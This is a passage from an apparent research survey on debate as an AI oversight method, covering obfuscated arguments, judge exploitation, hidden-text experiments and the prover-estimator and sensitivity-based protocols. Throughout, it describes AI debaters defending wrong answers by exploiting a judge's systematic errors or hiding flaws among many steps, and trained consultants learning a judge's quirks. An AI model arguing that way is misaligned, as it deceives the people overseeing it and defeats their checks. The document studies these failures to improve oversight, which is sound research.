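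This makes obfuscation hard to study. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. If a critic finds such an error but has no room to explain it, its turn may look like that of a critic that found nothing. The standard format also ends after one critique, so the debaters cannot break a disputed step into smaller ones over several rounds, as the 2018 proposal intended. Removing the limits leaves room for a long exchange, but the critic then wins by exploiting the judge, so its wins don't show whether it could find the flaw.

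Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, with its reasoning switched off and its visible answer limited to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a critique alone protected accuracy better than no critique, and adding a rebuttal protected it further. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference. More rounds might therefore be worthwhile when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. But the debates were poor. The critic mostly invented errors, and the proposer answered with emphatic accusations.

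### Choosing from many drafts instead of training

Training debaters is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested a cheaper substitute in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model acted as the judge. The researchers could then calculate, for example, how accurate the proposer would be if it submitted the most successful of ten solutions and the critic submitted either a random critique or the most damaging of ten.

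The experiment used 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone could make the proposer less accurate, and adding a critique counteracted that loss in programming and formal proofs. Selecting the most damaging critique made almost no further difference on average, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. The method also cannot show what a model would learn from many questions together, which is probably how a general habit of obfuscation would develop.

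Two of the programming questions are more informative than the averages. In one, a program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. A weak critique covered several small cases but didn't identify a mistake. A stronger one used the case of a centre with two neighbours, where it said the right answer was 4 and the formula gives 6. The judge was then certain that the program was wrong, which was correct, but the 4 in the critique was also wrong. The right answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one neighbour and reaching the other takes four more steps on average.

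In the other, a program searched for the lowest cost with a method that is reliable only if costs fall to a single low point and then rise. The critic objected that the costs might not follow this pattern, and that appears to be the real flaw. But even the most damaging critique included no input that would make the program fail.

### Telling exploitation from obfuscation

Judge exploitation and obfuscation can both make a wrong answer win. A debater who exploits the judge relies on the judge's systematic errors, such as trusting confident or long text. The opponent may see exactly what is wrong and still lose. With obfuscation, the opponent cannot find the faulty step.

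When a critic gets a correct solution rejected, as the Qwen critic did, the cause cannot be an obfuscated argument in the solution, because the solution has no flaw to hide. When a proposer fools the judge in training without a critic, we can't tell whether an opponent would have found the flaw.

For a wrong solution that wins despite a critic, the transcript and a few follow-up checks can help to tell the two apart:

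| What to check | Judge exploitation | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| The visible critique | May name the faulty step, which the judge ignores | Names no step, or attacks a sound one |
| The critic's hidden reasoning | May identify the flaw | Shows a serious search that fails |
| A different or more careful judge | Often reaches the right verdict | Still cannot find the flaw |
| The solution without its persuasive language | Loses much of its force | Is just as hard to check |

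Kenton and colleagues publish a debate in which the critic clearly found the flaw. The task was to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer derived a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. In a reply limited to 100 words, the critic objected that the relevant equation has only one real solution at that value, while the problem requires three. The judge worked through the objection and ruled against the proposer. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution had mishandled a special case, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the claim.

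A vague critique is harder to interpret. One of the prompts told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it". If the critic found no mistake, it had to point the judge to the part that most needed checking. A critic following this prompt would write much the same thing about a sound solution as about one with a flaw it couldn't find. A reader would need the answer key to tell the two cases apart, and would also need the hidden reasoning to know how hard the critic had looked.

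Arnesen and colleagues replaced the original judge with GPT-4o, which they had not trained, and had it judge debaters and consultants at different stages of training. For debaters, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to appeal to the quirks of the original judge. However, both judges are language models and may share weaknesses, so an argument that persuades both could still be exploiting an error.

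The program with the unreliable search method was not an obfuscated argument by these criteria, because the critic identified what appears to be the faulty step and lacked only a demonstration of the fault.

A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues is more ambiguous. They used the true answers to train a critic on solutions from a model that did not change. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. A critic that can identify a wrong solution but can't convince the judge is in the position that Barnes and Christiano describe. But Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been stubborn or inconsistent, and the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Telling these explanations apart would require checking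 whether the critic named the faulty step in each wrong solution, and the researchers did not analyse these transcripts in detail.

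## Whether any debate so far contained an argument nobody could check

The physics arguments from 2020 are still the clearest examples of arguments whose flaws neither side could find. Michael, Khan, Kenton, Arnesen, Elasky and their colleagues have since reported many wrong verdicts but no new argument of this kind, though most of them were not looking for one.

Michael and colleagues come closest to a negative result. They write that they "don't observe obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem" in their debates, and suggest that researchers who use harder questions keep watching for them. But this is an informal observation. After each session, participants filled in a form about the evidence, the arguments' accuracy and clarity, and how directly the debaters had answered each other. The form had no question about claims that a debater believed were false but could not refute, so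 a debater could have mentioned one only if they happened to think of it when explaining why they had won or lost.

Michael and colleagues also point out that their debates were free-form and relied on quotations, while the physics debates followed rules for splitting an argument into parts. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, because Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could use the same tactic in free-form debates, though it was less clear how much it helped them there. A dishonest debater who is free to be vague or to misread the opponent on purpose has easier ways to cause confusion.

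### The four tests applied

An argument passes all four tests if it has a real flaw, the flaw affects only a few particular steps, an equally able opponent who knows the right answer can't locate it, and the judge can't tell the argument from a long, sound one. The table shows how far each kind of experiment has established each of these conditions.

| Experiments | Flaw exists | Flaw is rare and local | Opponent cannot locate it | Judge cannot tell it from a sound argument |
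|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics debates, 2020 | Yes | Yes, by construction | Yes, in the authors' judgement | Yes, in the authors' judgement; not measured with judges |
| Hidden text | Usually | Not measured | Not measured, but unlikely | Not measured |
| Visible mathematics and code | Yes, in wrong solutions | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Trained debaters | Usually, when defending a wrong answer | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

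The entry for hidden texts is "usually" because the answer key is sometimes wrong. After their debates, the New York debaters rated about 10% of the answers marked correct as arguable and another 3% as more wrong than right. In those cases, the supposedly dishonest side may have had a good argument. The same doubt applies to the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained, because they also argued about QuALITY stories.

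Most "not measured" entries are there because an answer key doesn't show which step of an argument fails. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues had the judge decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, regardless of the reasoning, so a solution with a flawed proof counted as correct if its final answer happened to be right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a pilot debate on mathematics in which the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. The proposer asserted that a certain straight-line sequence gives the maximum, and the critic accepted this without checking it. The final answer was right. The researchers left problems like this out of their main experiments because the answer key and the quality of the reasoning could support different verdicts.

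The last column depends on more than how many judges were mistaken. Judges in that study approved wrong solutions in 8% to 19% of debates, depending on the models, so they missed some flaws. But to pass the fourth test, an argument must also look the same to the judge as a long, sound argument whose opponent claims it contains an error somewhere. No experiment in the table set up that comparison for its judges. Carro and colleagues, who gave each debater three turns on a specialist subject, likewise measured what the judges concluded and how confident they were.

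### Two different gaps

Hiding a text from the judge widens the gap in knowledge between the judge and the debaters. Obfuscation needs a gap between what the honest debater can work out and what that debater would have to work out to refute the argument, and hiding the text from the judge does not create that gap.

A debater who has read the whole story can usually refute a false claim about it with a quotation. In one of the New York debates, about the story "Rx", a debater said that a doctor from the Red service and a doctor from the Green service divided their work equally. The opponent quoted the Green doctor telling his colleague, "This is a medical case and it's all yours."

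Obfuscation can occur without hidden material. In the physics debates, everyone could read the whole question, and Barnes still could not find the flaw in her own argument.

In the basic theoretical model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to an incorrect step, and the judge checks that step. This works because the second debater can also carry out every step, so it can always find the error. A hidden-text debate works in much the same way, except that the judge checks a quotation instead of a step.

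Obfuscation appears only in an extended version of the model, where debaters can use heuristics learned in training to answer some questions quickly but not others. A dishonest debater can fill an argument with questions the heuristics can't answer and get exactly one of them wrong. Neither debater knows which one, so the opponent has to work through them all. In debates about a short story, the debaters can read the text, so they rarely have this problem.

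Researchers sometimes describe obfuscation without distinguishing the two gaps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* says one protocol against it reduces the risk of arguments that are "persuasive but difficult for the judge to evaluate". Many misleading quotations from a hidden story would fit that description. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, instead defines the problem as one in which a debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that the opponent cannot efficiently refute. Few arguments about a short story would meet that definition.

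Other critics of hidden texts mostly object that the judge should be less able than the debaters, not just less informed. An experimenter could meet that objection with a weaker judge or a harder subject, but the honest debater might still find every flaw easily.

### Fifty-six rounds

There is also a limit to how long a story can stay hidden. In the New York debates, the two debaters could together quote 500 characters in each round, and the stories averaged 27,700 characters. If they always used their full allowance and never repeated themselves, the number of rounds needed to reveal an average story would be

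$$\frac{27{,}700}{500} = 55.4.$$

The judge would have the whole story after 56 rounds. At the rate people actually quoted new text in these debates, 362 characters a round, it would take 77 rounds.

No judge would let a debate go on that long. Judges lose 0.05 points for each extra round, so even one who ended up certain of the right answer would score −2.75, much worse than if they had given each answer 50% at the start.

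The calculation still shows what sort of difficulty the judge faces. The judge is missing a fixed amount of text, and each new quotation supplies some of it. Reading more of an obfuscated argument doesn't make it easier to check in this way. A judge could read all 1,024 statements in Barnes and Christiano's logical example and still not know which one is false, and the debaters wouldn't know either. The honest debater in a story debate also needs far fewer than 56 rounds, because the passage that matters fits in one.

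### Claims that something is nowhere in the story

One kind of claim about a story does have the structure of an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater who says that nothing in the story supports the other answer is in effect making a separate claim about every part of the text. An average story has about 111 pieces of 250 characters, the most that one debater could quote in a round. If only one piece contains the decisive passage, 110 of the 111 claims are true. The claim that no interval contains a factor of RSA-2048 has the same form.

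A dishonest consultant in the New York study could simply deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. The researchers recorded this tactic in notes from their regular sessions on what had gone wrong. They advised judges to ask for extracts from parts of the story that the consultant had not mentioned, even parts chosen at random. Random requests are a weak defence, because if the decisive passage is in one of 111 pieces, ten requests have only about a 9% chance of finding it.

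In a debate, however, the opponent has read the story and can go straight to the passage. The claim has a rare, local flaw, but it fails the third test because the opponent can locate the flaw.

A debater's true claim that something is not in the story is harder to verify. No short quotation can prove it, and the judge can't check the whole text, so the judge has to reason that the opponent would have quoted the passage if it existed. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that if judges could not rely on this kind of reasoning, they might have to accept only claims with positive proof, which would sacrifice some of the power of the 2018 proposal. Obfuscation makes this reasoning unsafe, but it is fairly safe for a short story because a competent opponent can search all of it.

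The debate about "Rx" also depended on whether something was in the story. The judge had to choose between "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown" as the specialties of the Red and Green doctors. The debater defending "Blood, Brain" opened by admitting that both answers were wrong, and quoted a passage that gives the specialties as medicine and surgery. The rest of the debate was about what the question's writer might have been thinking. The judge, "deeply confused", settled on 60% for "Unknown", which the answer key marked as correct. The debate was confusing and the question was faulty, but one debater had identified the fault in the first speech.

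### The mistaken debates

A few of the 24 human debates that the New York judges got wrong may have contained an obfuscated argument. The researchers labelled one of these debates as difficult to follow even for an attentive judge, which is how an obfuscated argument might seem to a judge. But an argument can confuse a judge even when the opponent easily sees its flaw, so the label doesn't show that the argument was obfuscated. The researchers listed this label among the honest debater's errors, next to failing to use good evidence, which suggests they thought a better debater could have cleared up the confusion.

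Another label applied to just one debate, in which the correct answer was only implicit and required large inferences or guesses. The honest debater in such a case might know the answer but have no quotation that proves it, much like an expert who is rightly confident but can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. This differs from obfuscation. The dishonest argument may not contain a faulty step, because two readers can agree about every event in a story and still disagree about what it implies.

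A quotation can sometimes help even when the text only implies the answer. In a debate about a story called "The Avenger", the judge had to decide whether Robert, a superhuman created to fight alien invaders, had mixed feelings about killing his creator or had given himself over entirely to logic. The honest debater quoted Robert's account of a tear running down his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted him saying that he did not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. The judge stopped after the opening speeches, 70% confident in the wrong answer. With another round, the honest debater could have pointed out that the two passages contradict each other. Michael and colleagues published the debate as an example of a judge stopping too soon.

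The five mistaken debates in which the honest debater did not respond to the opponent are a more promising place to look. The debater may have been unable to answer the argument, but may also have run out of space, thought the argument too weak to bother with, or expected another round. The label doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset, so someone could read these five alongside the stories and check whether a quotation would have refuted the unanswered claims, as it usually would for a claim about what happens in a short story.

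The researchers labelled only the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict, so they would have missed an obfuscated argument in a debate that the honest side won for some other reason. This might have happened in the debate about the pipes if the point about perpetual motion had persuaded a judge.

### Errors that the critic missed

The experiments with visible code and puzzles contain more possible cases, because critics often failed to notice that a solution was wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of debates, depending on the pair of models. If these critics had known that the solutions were wrong and had searched for the flaws without finding them, they would have been in the position that Barnes and Christiano describe.

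When critics failed to point out an error, they mostly hadn't noticed it. Elasky and colleagues had another model review samples of the critics' reasoning. In 85% to 100% of the reviewed misses, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the solution against that instead of going back to the problem itself. On the visual puzzles, for instance, a critic might adopt the proposer's rule and confirm that the answer followed it, without asking whether the rule was right. The percentages are approximate because no person had checked the reviewing model's labels and the reviews did not cover the critic in the smaller Qwen pair.

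In one of the pilot mathematics debates, on a problem about 25 students and some candy, the proposer gave a short argument for 300, which was the wrong answer. The critic did not suspect that the answer was wrong and approved the argument, calling the derivation "logically sound".

These critics were fooled, so they couldn't help a judge. An obfuscated argument, by contrast, doesn't fool the opponent. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater has run a primality test and knows that the dishonest argument contains a mistake. The critics of programs and puzzles had no such independent evidence. They could learn that a solution was wrong only by examining it, and most stopped when it seemed right.

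The flaws in the wrong programs were probably not hard to find with the right tools, either. The researchers identified these programs by running them on hidden tests, so each one fails on at least one test input. Tracing that input through the program will generally lead to the fault. The critics had to reason about the code without the test results.

Among the trained debaters, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained on the true answers is the nearest case. It at least had some idea of which solutions were wrong, but it is not known whether it could say where they went wrong.

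### "Obfuscating the relevant evidence"

The New York paper attributes 52% of the errors in human consultancy to concealed evidence, though the wording of its abstract could suggest that the study found obfuscated arguments. The abstract attributes these errors to "debaters obfuscating the relevant evidence from the judge", and the paper's list of errors describes the same 52% as "Judge cannot extract key evidence from dishonest consultant". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also describes the finding as the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

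A consultancy can't pass the third test, because it has no opponent. One judge still extracted the evidence, in a session about "Muck Man", a story in which people become "changelings" by having their bodies altered to live on other planets. The consultant defended the wrong answer, that the main benefit of becoming a changeling was superhuman powers. An early quotation stopped just after the words "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge noticed and kept asking for the text that came next. Several rounds later the consultant provided the passage, in which high pay had attracted few people, so a law let convicts serve one year as a changeling in place of every five years of their sentence. This supported the other answer, that changelings provided efficient labour and got shorter sentences, and the judge eventually chose that answer.

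The judge worked this out by noticing a suspicious gap and persisting. An opponent who had read the story could have quoted the law in the opening speech.

### The case for hiding a text

Hidden-text experiments are still a sensible first test. If an honest debater can't win even by quoting the decisive evidence, there is little reason to expect success when the flaw in an argument is hard to find. Failure was a real possibility, since GPT-4 debated poorly and even the skilled human debaters sometimes missed important evidence. Success makes harder tests worth running.

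Concealed evidence is also a serious problem for anyone supervising AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws with a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not realise what those phrases meant. If a language model drafted a law, expert lawyers might have to check every line before anyone could trust it. A second drafter, as skilled as Moses and opposed to him, could point out the phrases that mattered. Hidden-text experiments test something close to this, and their results are encouraging.

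Michael and colleagues argue that the design is more realistic than giving the judge a short time with the story, as Parrish and colleagues had done, because it better represents a debate between systems that know far more than their judge. They also find it promising that judges usually reached the right answer after seeing so little of a story, because people will want to ask AI systems about bodies of knowledge they could never read themselves.

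There is also some theoretical support for treating limited access to a text as a reasonable stand-in for scarce human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents human judgement as an oracle that the participants can consult for yes-or-no answers, and measures the amount of supervision by how often the judge has to consult it. For example, a review of research on caffeine and learning involves deciding whether each study has clear methodological flaws. A person could make any one of these decisions, but making all of them would take too long. In the basic model, debate reduces the number of decisions the judge has to make to a constant, however long the review is. A judge who can check any line of a story, but only a few lines in total, is in a similar position. However, obfuscation arises in a different part of the theory.

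A hidden text could reproduce that part too if it were too large for the debaters to read. The same authors consider a computation with about as many steps as there are items in a language model's training data. The model may have learned to answer the question quickly, but it could not write out or check all those steps. An honest debater might face a similar problem with a huge collection of documents. Suppose the collection contains a million passages, one of them disproves the dishonest answer, and the honest debater can examine a thousand. If nothing indicates where to look, the chance of finding the passage is one in a thousand. The honest debater would then have difficulty refuting the claim that no such passage exists, and the judge would have difficulty checking it. For the comparison to hold, the honest debater would also need some other good reason to believe the passage was there,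 and a keyword search must not be enough to find it.

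## What protocols against obfuscation say should be measured

A debater can estimate in advance how long it will take to find one bad passage among a million, or one bad step among a thousand. Theorists trying to design debate rules that withstand obfuscated arguments have made such estimates exact. Their results depend on how few errors can overturn an argument and how many times the debaters must break its claims into smaller ones.

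Debaters could avoid obfuscation by writing out every step in a form a person can judge, but that is often far too much work. In a software example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another remedy. Suppose Alice claims to know which ranges contain no factor of a huge number. Bob multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Bob knows the factors, so he can catch the copy if it pretends to know more than it does. But the planted question has to look like the real one, and for some problems, such as certain puzzles built from cryptographic hash functions, nobody can easily make up an example with a known solution. The copy might also admit that it doesn't know. That counts against Alice only if the two questions are equally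 hard, and the researchers had no usable definition of "equally hard".

### Prover-estimator debate

In the earlier rules, Bob had to say which of Alice's subclaims was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this requirement in prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks claims down and chooses where the debate goes next. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the claims are to be true. The debate runs as follows:

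1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true in each combination.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the new claim.
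5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice earns points by predicting Bob's mistakes, and Bob loses whatever she gains. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims then imply an 80% chance, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains 0.6 on average. If she had said "too high", she would have lost 0.6. If his probabilities for the subclaims still imply 20%, she gains nothing and the debate continues. In the last round, the judge's decision replaces Bob's probabilities for the subclaims.

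The points at stake grow by a fixed factor each round, so catching Bob late outweighs all of Alice's earlier losses. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate, which lets an honest Alice earn something from an honest Bob.

Now suppose that Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims. Nine are true and one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average, her gain is

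$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Bob has defended himself without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare him to a programmer reviewing someone else's code, who may not be able to find a bug but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

They prove that Bob always has such a strategy, and that it takes computation comparable to Alice's. But the proof's method for constructing the strategy needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

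The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it requires Bob to adapt to the strategy Alice has chosen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice during training.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which explains the protocol to a wider audience, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes similar debaters, such as two copies of one model, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

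### Why an honest argument has to be stable

The same rules can let a dishonest Bob defeat an honest Alice. Suppose Alice defends a true claim that depends on ten true subclaims. Bob says the claim is certainly false. When she splits it, he says exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his first answer. He was completely wrong about the main claim, but he is only 10 percentage points off on any subclaim Alice can pick. If she splits that subclaim into ten more, he can reduce his error to one percentage point.

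An honest Bob gave the same probabilities for the obfuscated argument, so the protocol cannot distinguish a sound argument of this form from one with a single hidden flaw.

An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors about the parts cannot add up to a large error about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition $\rho$-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the probability he implies for the main claim is within $\rho\epsilon$ of the truth. If ten subclaims all have to be true, $\rho$ is 10. If a majority of studies decides whether a drug works, and two thirds say that it does, $\rho$ is 4. Bob then has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on some studies to reverse the result completely.

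With a stable argument, an honest Alice earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, where $d$ is the number of times the debaters split a claim. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$. If Bob instead picked subclaims at random, it would grow as $q^d$.

If Alice has no stable argument, she can lose even when she is right, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Requiring stability rules out many honest arguments, including any mathematical proof in which every step must hold. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

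Barnes praised the technical work but wrote in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the protocol does not solve her original examples. Her concern was always how to tell certain long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge who rejects everything suspicious is safe from obfuscation but still can't tell the two apart. This objection seems right, and the protocol's designers largely accept it.

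Nobody knows how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof, using majority votes, that such arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. That proof used an earlier definition of stability, which led to an error in the protocol's main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the theorem and introduced the definition given above.

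In the same discussion, the researcher Jacob Pfau suggested a way to find out how common stable arguments are. Debaters would argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they would see the textbook's proof. This experiment would also hide a text from the judge, but it would test whether honest debaters can find several separate reasons for a true answer. Pfau acknowledged that it is unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

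### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, does not use Bob's probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can object that too few errors would overturn the claim, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine, and the debate continues with that one. After a set number of rounds, a human judge checks the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

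In the paper's example, an AI agent has written a social science study and must justify a statistical assumption. The debaters agree to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. Each subclaim is that one particular paper is correct and supports the assumption.

Suppose that there are many papers and Alice says that a share $a$ of them, more than half, support the assumption. If most papers in fact do not, she must be wrong about at least a share $a - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Bob picks at random from the papers that she says are supportive. His chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least $(a - \tfrac{1}{2})/a$. The sensitivity of her argument is one divided by this chance:

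$$\rho = \frac{a}{a - \tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her, the sensitivity is 4, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim.

With a small number of papers, it is better to count the errors directly. If Alice says 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single error would leave her with 49 and no majority. Bob may have to find that one error among 50 papers, so the sensitivity is 50, whereas the formula for large numbers would give 100. The table shows how sensitivity changes with the number of papers Alice relies on. The last column gives the sensitivity cubed, which applies to a debate with three rounds of splitting.

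| Alice's argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Sensitivity cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers must support the claim, and all do | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |
| A majority must, and 50 do | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| A majority must, and 60 do | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| A majority must, and 66 do | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| A majority must, and 75 do | 26 | 2.9 | 24 |

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. It comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Bob gives each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i$ of zero or more. Any set of subclaims that would overturn the main claim if Alice were wrong about all of them must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

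$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i.$$

If Alice's main claim is false, the subclaims she is wrong about form one of these sets, so their total weight is at least 1. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so his chance of picking a wrong one is at least $1/\rho$. The definition of stability uses the same $\rho$, so both protocols work for the same class of problems.

Bob has to make a lucky choice at every level. If the debaters split claims $d$ times and the sensitivity is never above $\rho$, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this is 1 in $4^3$, or 1 in 64. About 190 runs would give a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. If each split has 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take $99^3$ checks, or about 970,000.

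Depth can make even a mildly sensitive argument very hard to check. In Barnes and Christiano's example from formal logic, the dishonest debater repeatedly splits a statement into two others that must both be true. Each split has a sensitivity of 2, so it would pass a limit of 4. But over ten levels the sensitivities multiply to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which is also the number of statements at the bottom. Bob would do no better than someone checking those statements at random. Anyone using this protocol has to choose the sensitivity limit and the depth together.

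The new protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate in two ways. They apply to each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, but he does need to know how the subclaims combine, and the debaters must agree on this at the start. A majority vote is an easy rule to state exactly, but people arguing freely about a story or a physics puzzle seldom say how many of their points could fail before they would change their minds.

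### Why no protocol of this kind can do better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that better rules could not reduce this cost by much. Suppose that every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$. A checker who wants to reach the right verdict with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, whatever the correct answers at the bottom turn out to be, needs at least

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$$

human judgments. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 90% reliability, that comes to at least 52. The bound applies even if the checker can see the entire argument from the start and Bob is honest.

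The proof uses bottom-level claims that the checker is unlikely to examine. If the argument is sensitive, changing the correct answers for some set of these claims alone makes the conclusion false, but the checker will usually reach the same verdict as before.

The result assumes that each claim at the bottom needs its own human judgment. It also treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that a checker can ask a person a question and get an answer but can't examine how the person reached it. Complexity theorists have found much stronger protocols for problems where the checker can inspect the computation. The paper describes doing this with human judgment as implausible, because it would require something like reading the judgment's code. It leaves open whether relaxing the assumption in some other way could help.

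The bound also describes the worst case. An expert may have a good idea of which claims are likely to be wrong and find the flaw much sooner.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reaches a similar limit without using a second debater. It points out that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. In its protocols, a single system tries to convince a verifier who can ask for a few human judgments. If changing a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments would not change the result, the verifier needs a number of judgments roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If every judgment matters, the verifier may have to check them all. The paper suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

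For very stable arguments, a second debater may therefore add little to random checking. In the two-thirds example, a random check of all the papers has at least a one in six chance of finding an error. If Bob picks only from the papers that Alice calls supportive, his chance is one in four.

### What an experimenter can predict

These results identify two quantities that experimenters can change while keeping the subject and the debaters the same. Alice could claim 50 supporting papers in one debate and 66 in another, or the debaters could split her claims twice in one debate and three times in another. The theory predicts how much work each change makes for an opponent who has no idea where the flaw is. At a sensitivity of 4, for example, a third level of splitting should raise the number of runs from about 16 to 64.

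If an opponent's search gets longer at the predicted rate, the opponent probably has no shortcut. If the opponent finds the flaw after a few checks no matter how deep the argument is, the flaw was recognisable and the argument wasn't obfuscated.

A highly sensitive argument can still be easy to check. An honest proof that a number is composite may depend on every lemma, but Barnes notes that debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is correct. She would like a protocol that distinguishes arguments in which the debaters would know where any flaw was from arguments in which they wouldn't. Sensitivity measures how much damage an error can do, so experimenters would have to measure separately how hard the error is to find.

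The judge's effort is a poor guide to obfuscation. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read if both debaters have unlimited computing power. If Alice writes out a computation of about a million operations and Bob points to a wrong one, the judge reads only 23 bits, 20 to learn which operation Bob means and three to check it. The judge can read so little because Bob has already found the error, and the calculation ignores how long that took him. Hidden-text experiments that record how much of a story the judge saw also measure only the judge's effort.

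Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest a way to measure the opponent's side. After one model writes an argument, the experimenter asks both models for the probability that each step is true and compares their probabilities. If the argument is obfuscated, the opponent should be almost certain that the conclusion is false but consider each step very likely to be true. An opponent who was simply fooled by the argument would believe the conclusion as well as the steps.

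### A trial with small models

In June 2026, Guan and Hou published the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions from QuALITY but showed the story to both the prover and the estimator, so this was not a hidden-text debate in the usual sense.

Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They checked each final claim several times and took a majority vote. The estimator's penalty for giving a claim probability $p$ was

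$$(y - p)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Always answering 50% would therefore cost 0.25 per claim. Guan and Hou ran up to 100 rounds of training, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also failed to improve steadily, although they trained for longer. The largest version took four days to complete 120 rounds.

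A debate from the three-billion-parameter version shows what went wrong. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator's answers were close to 50% at every level, even though it had access to the story.

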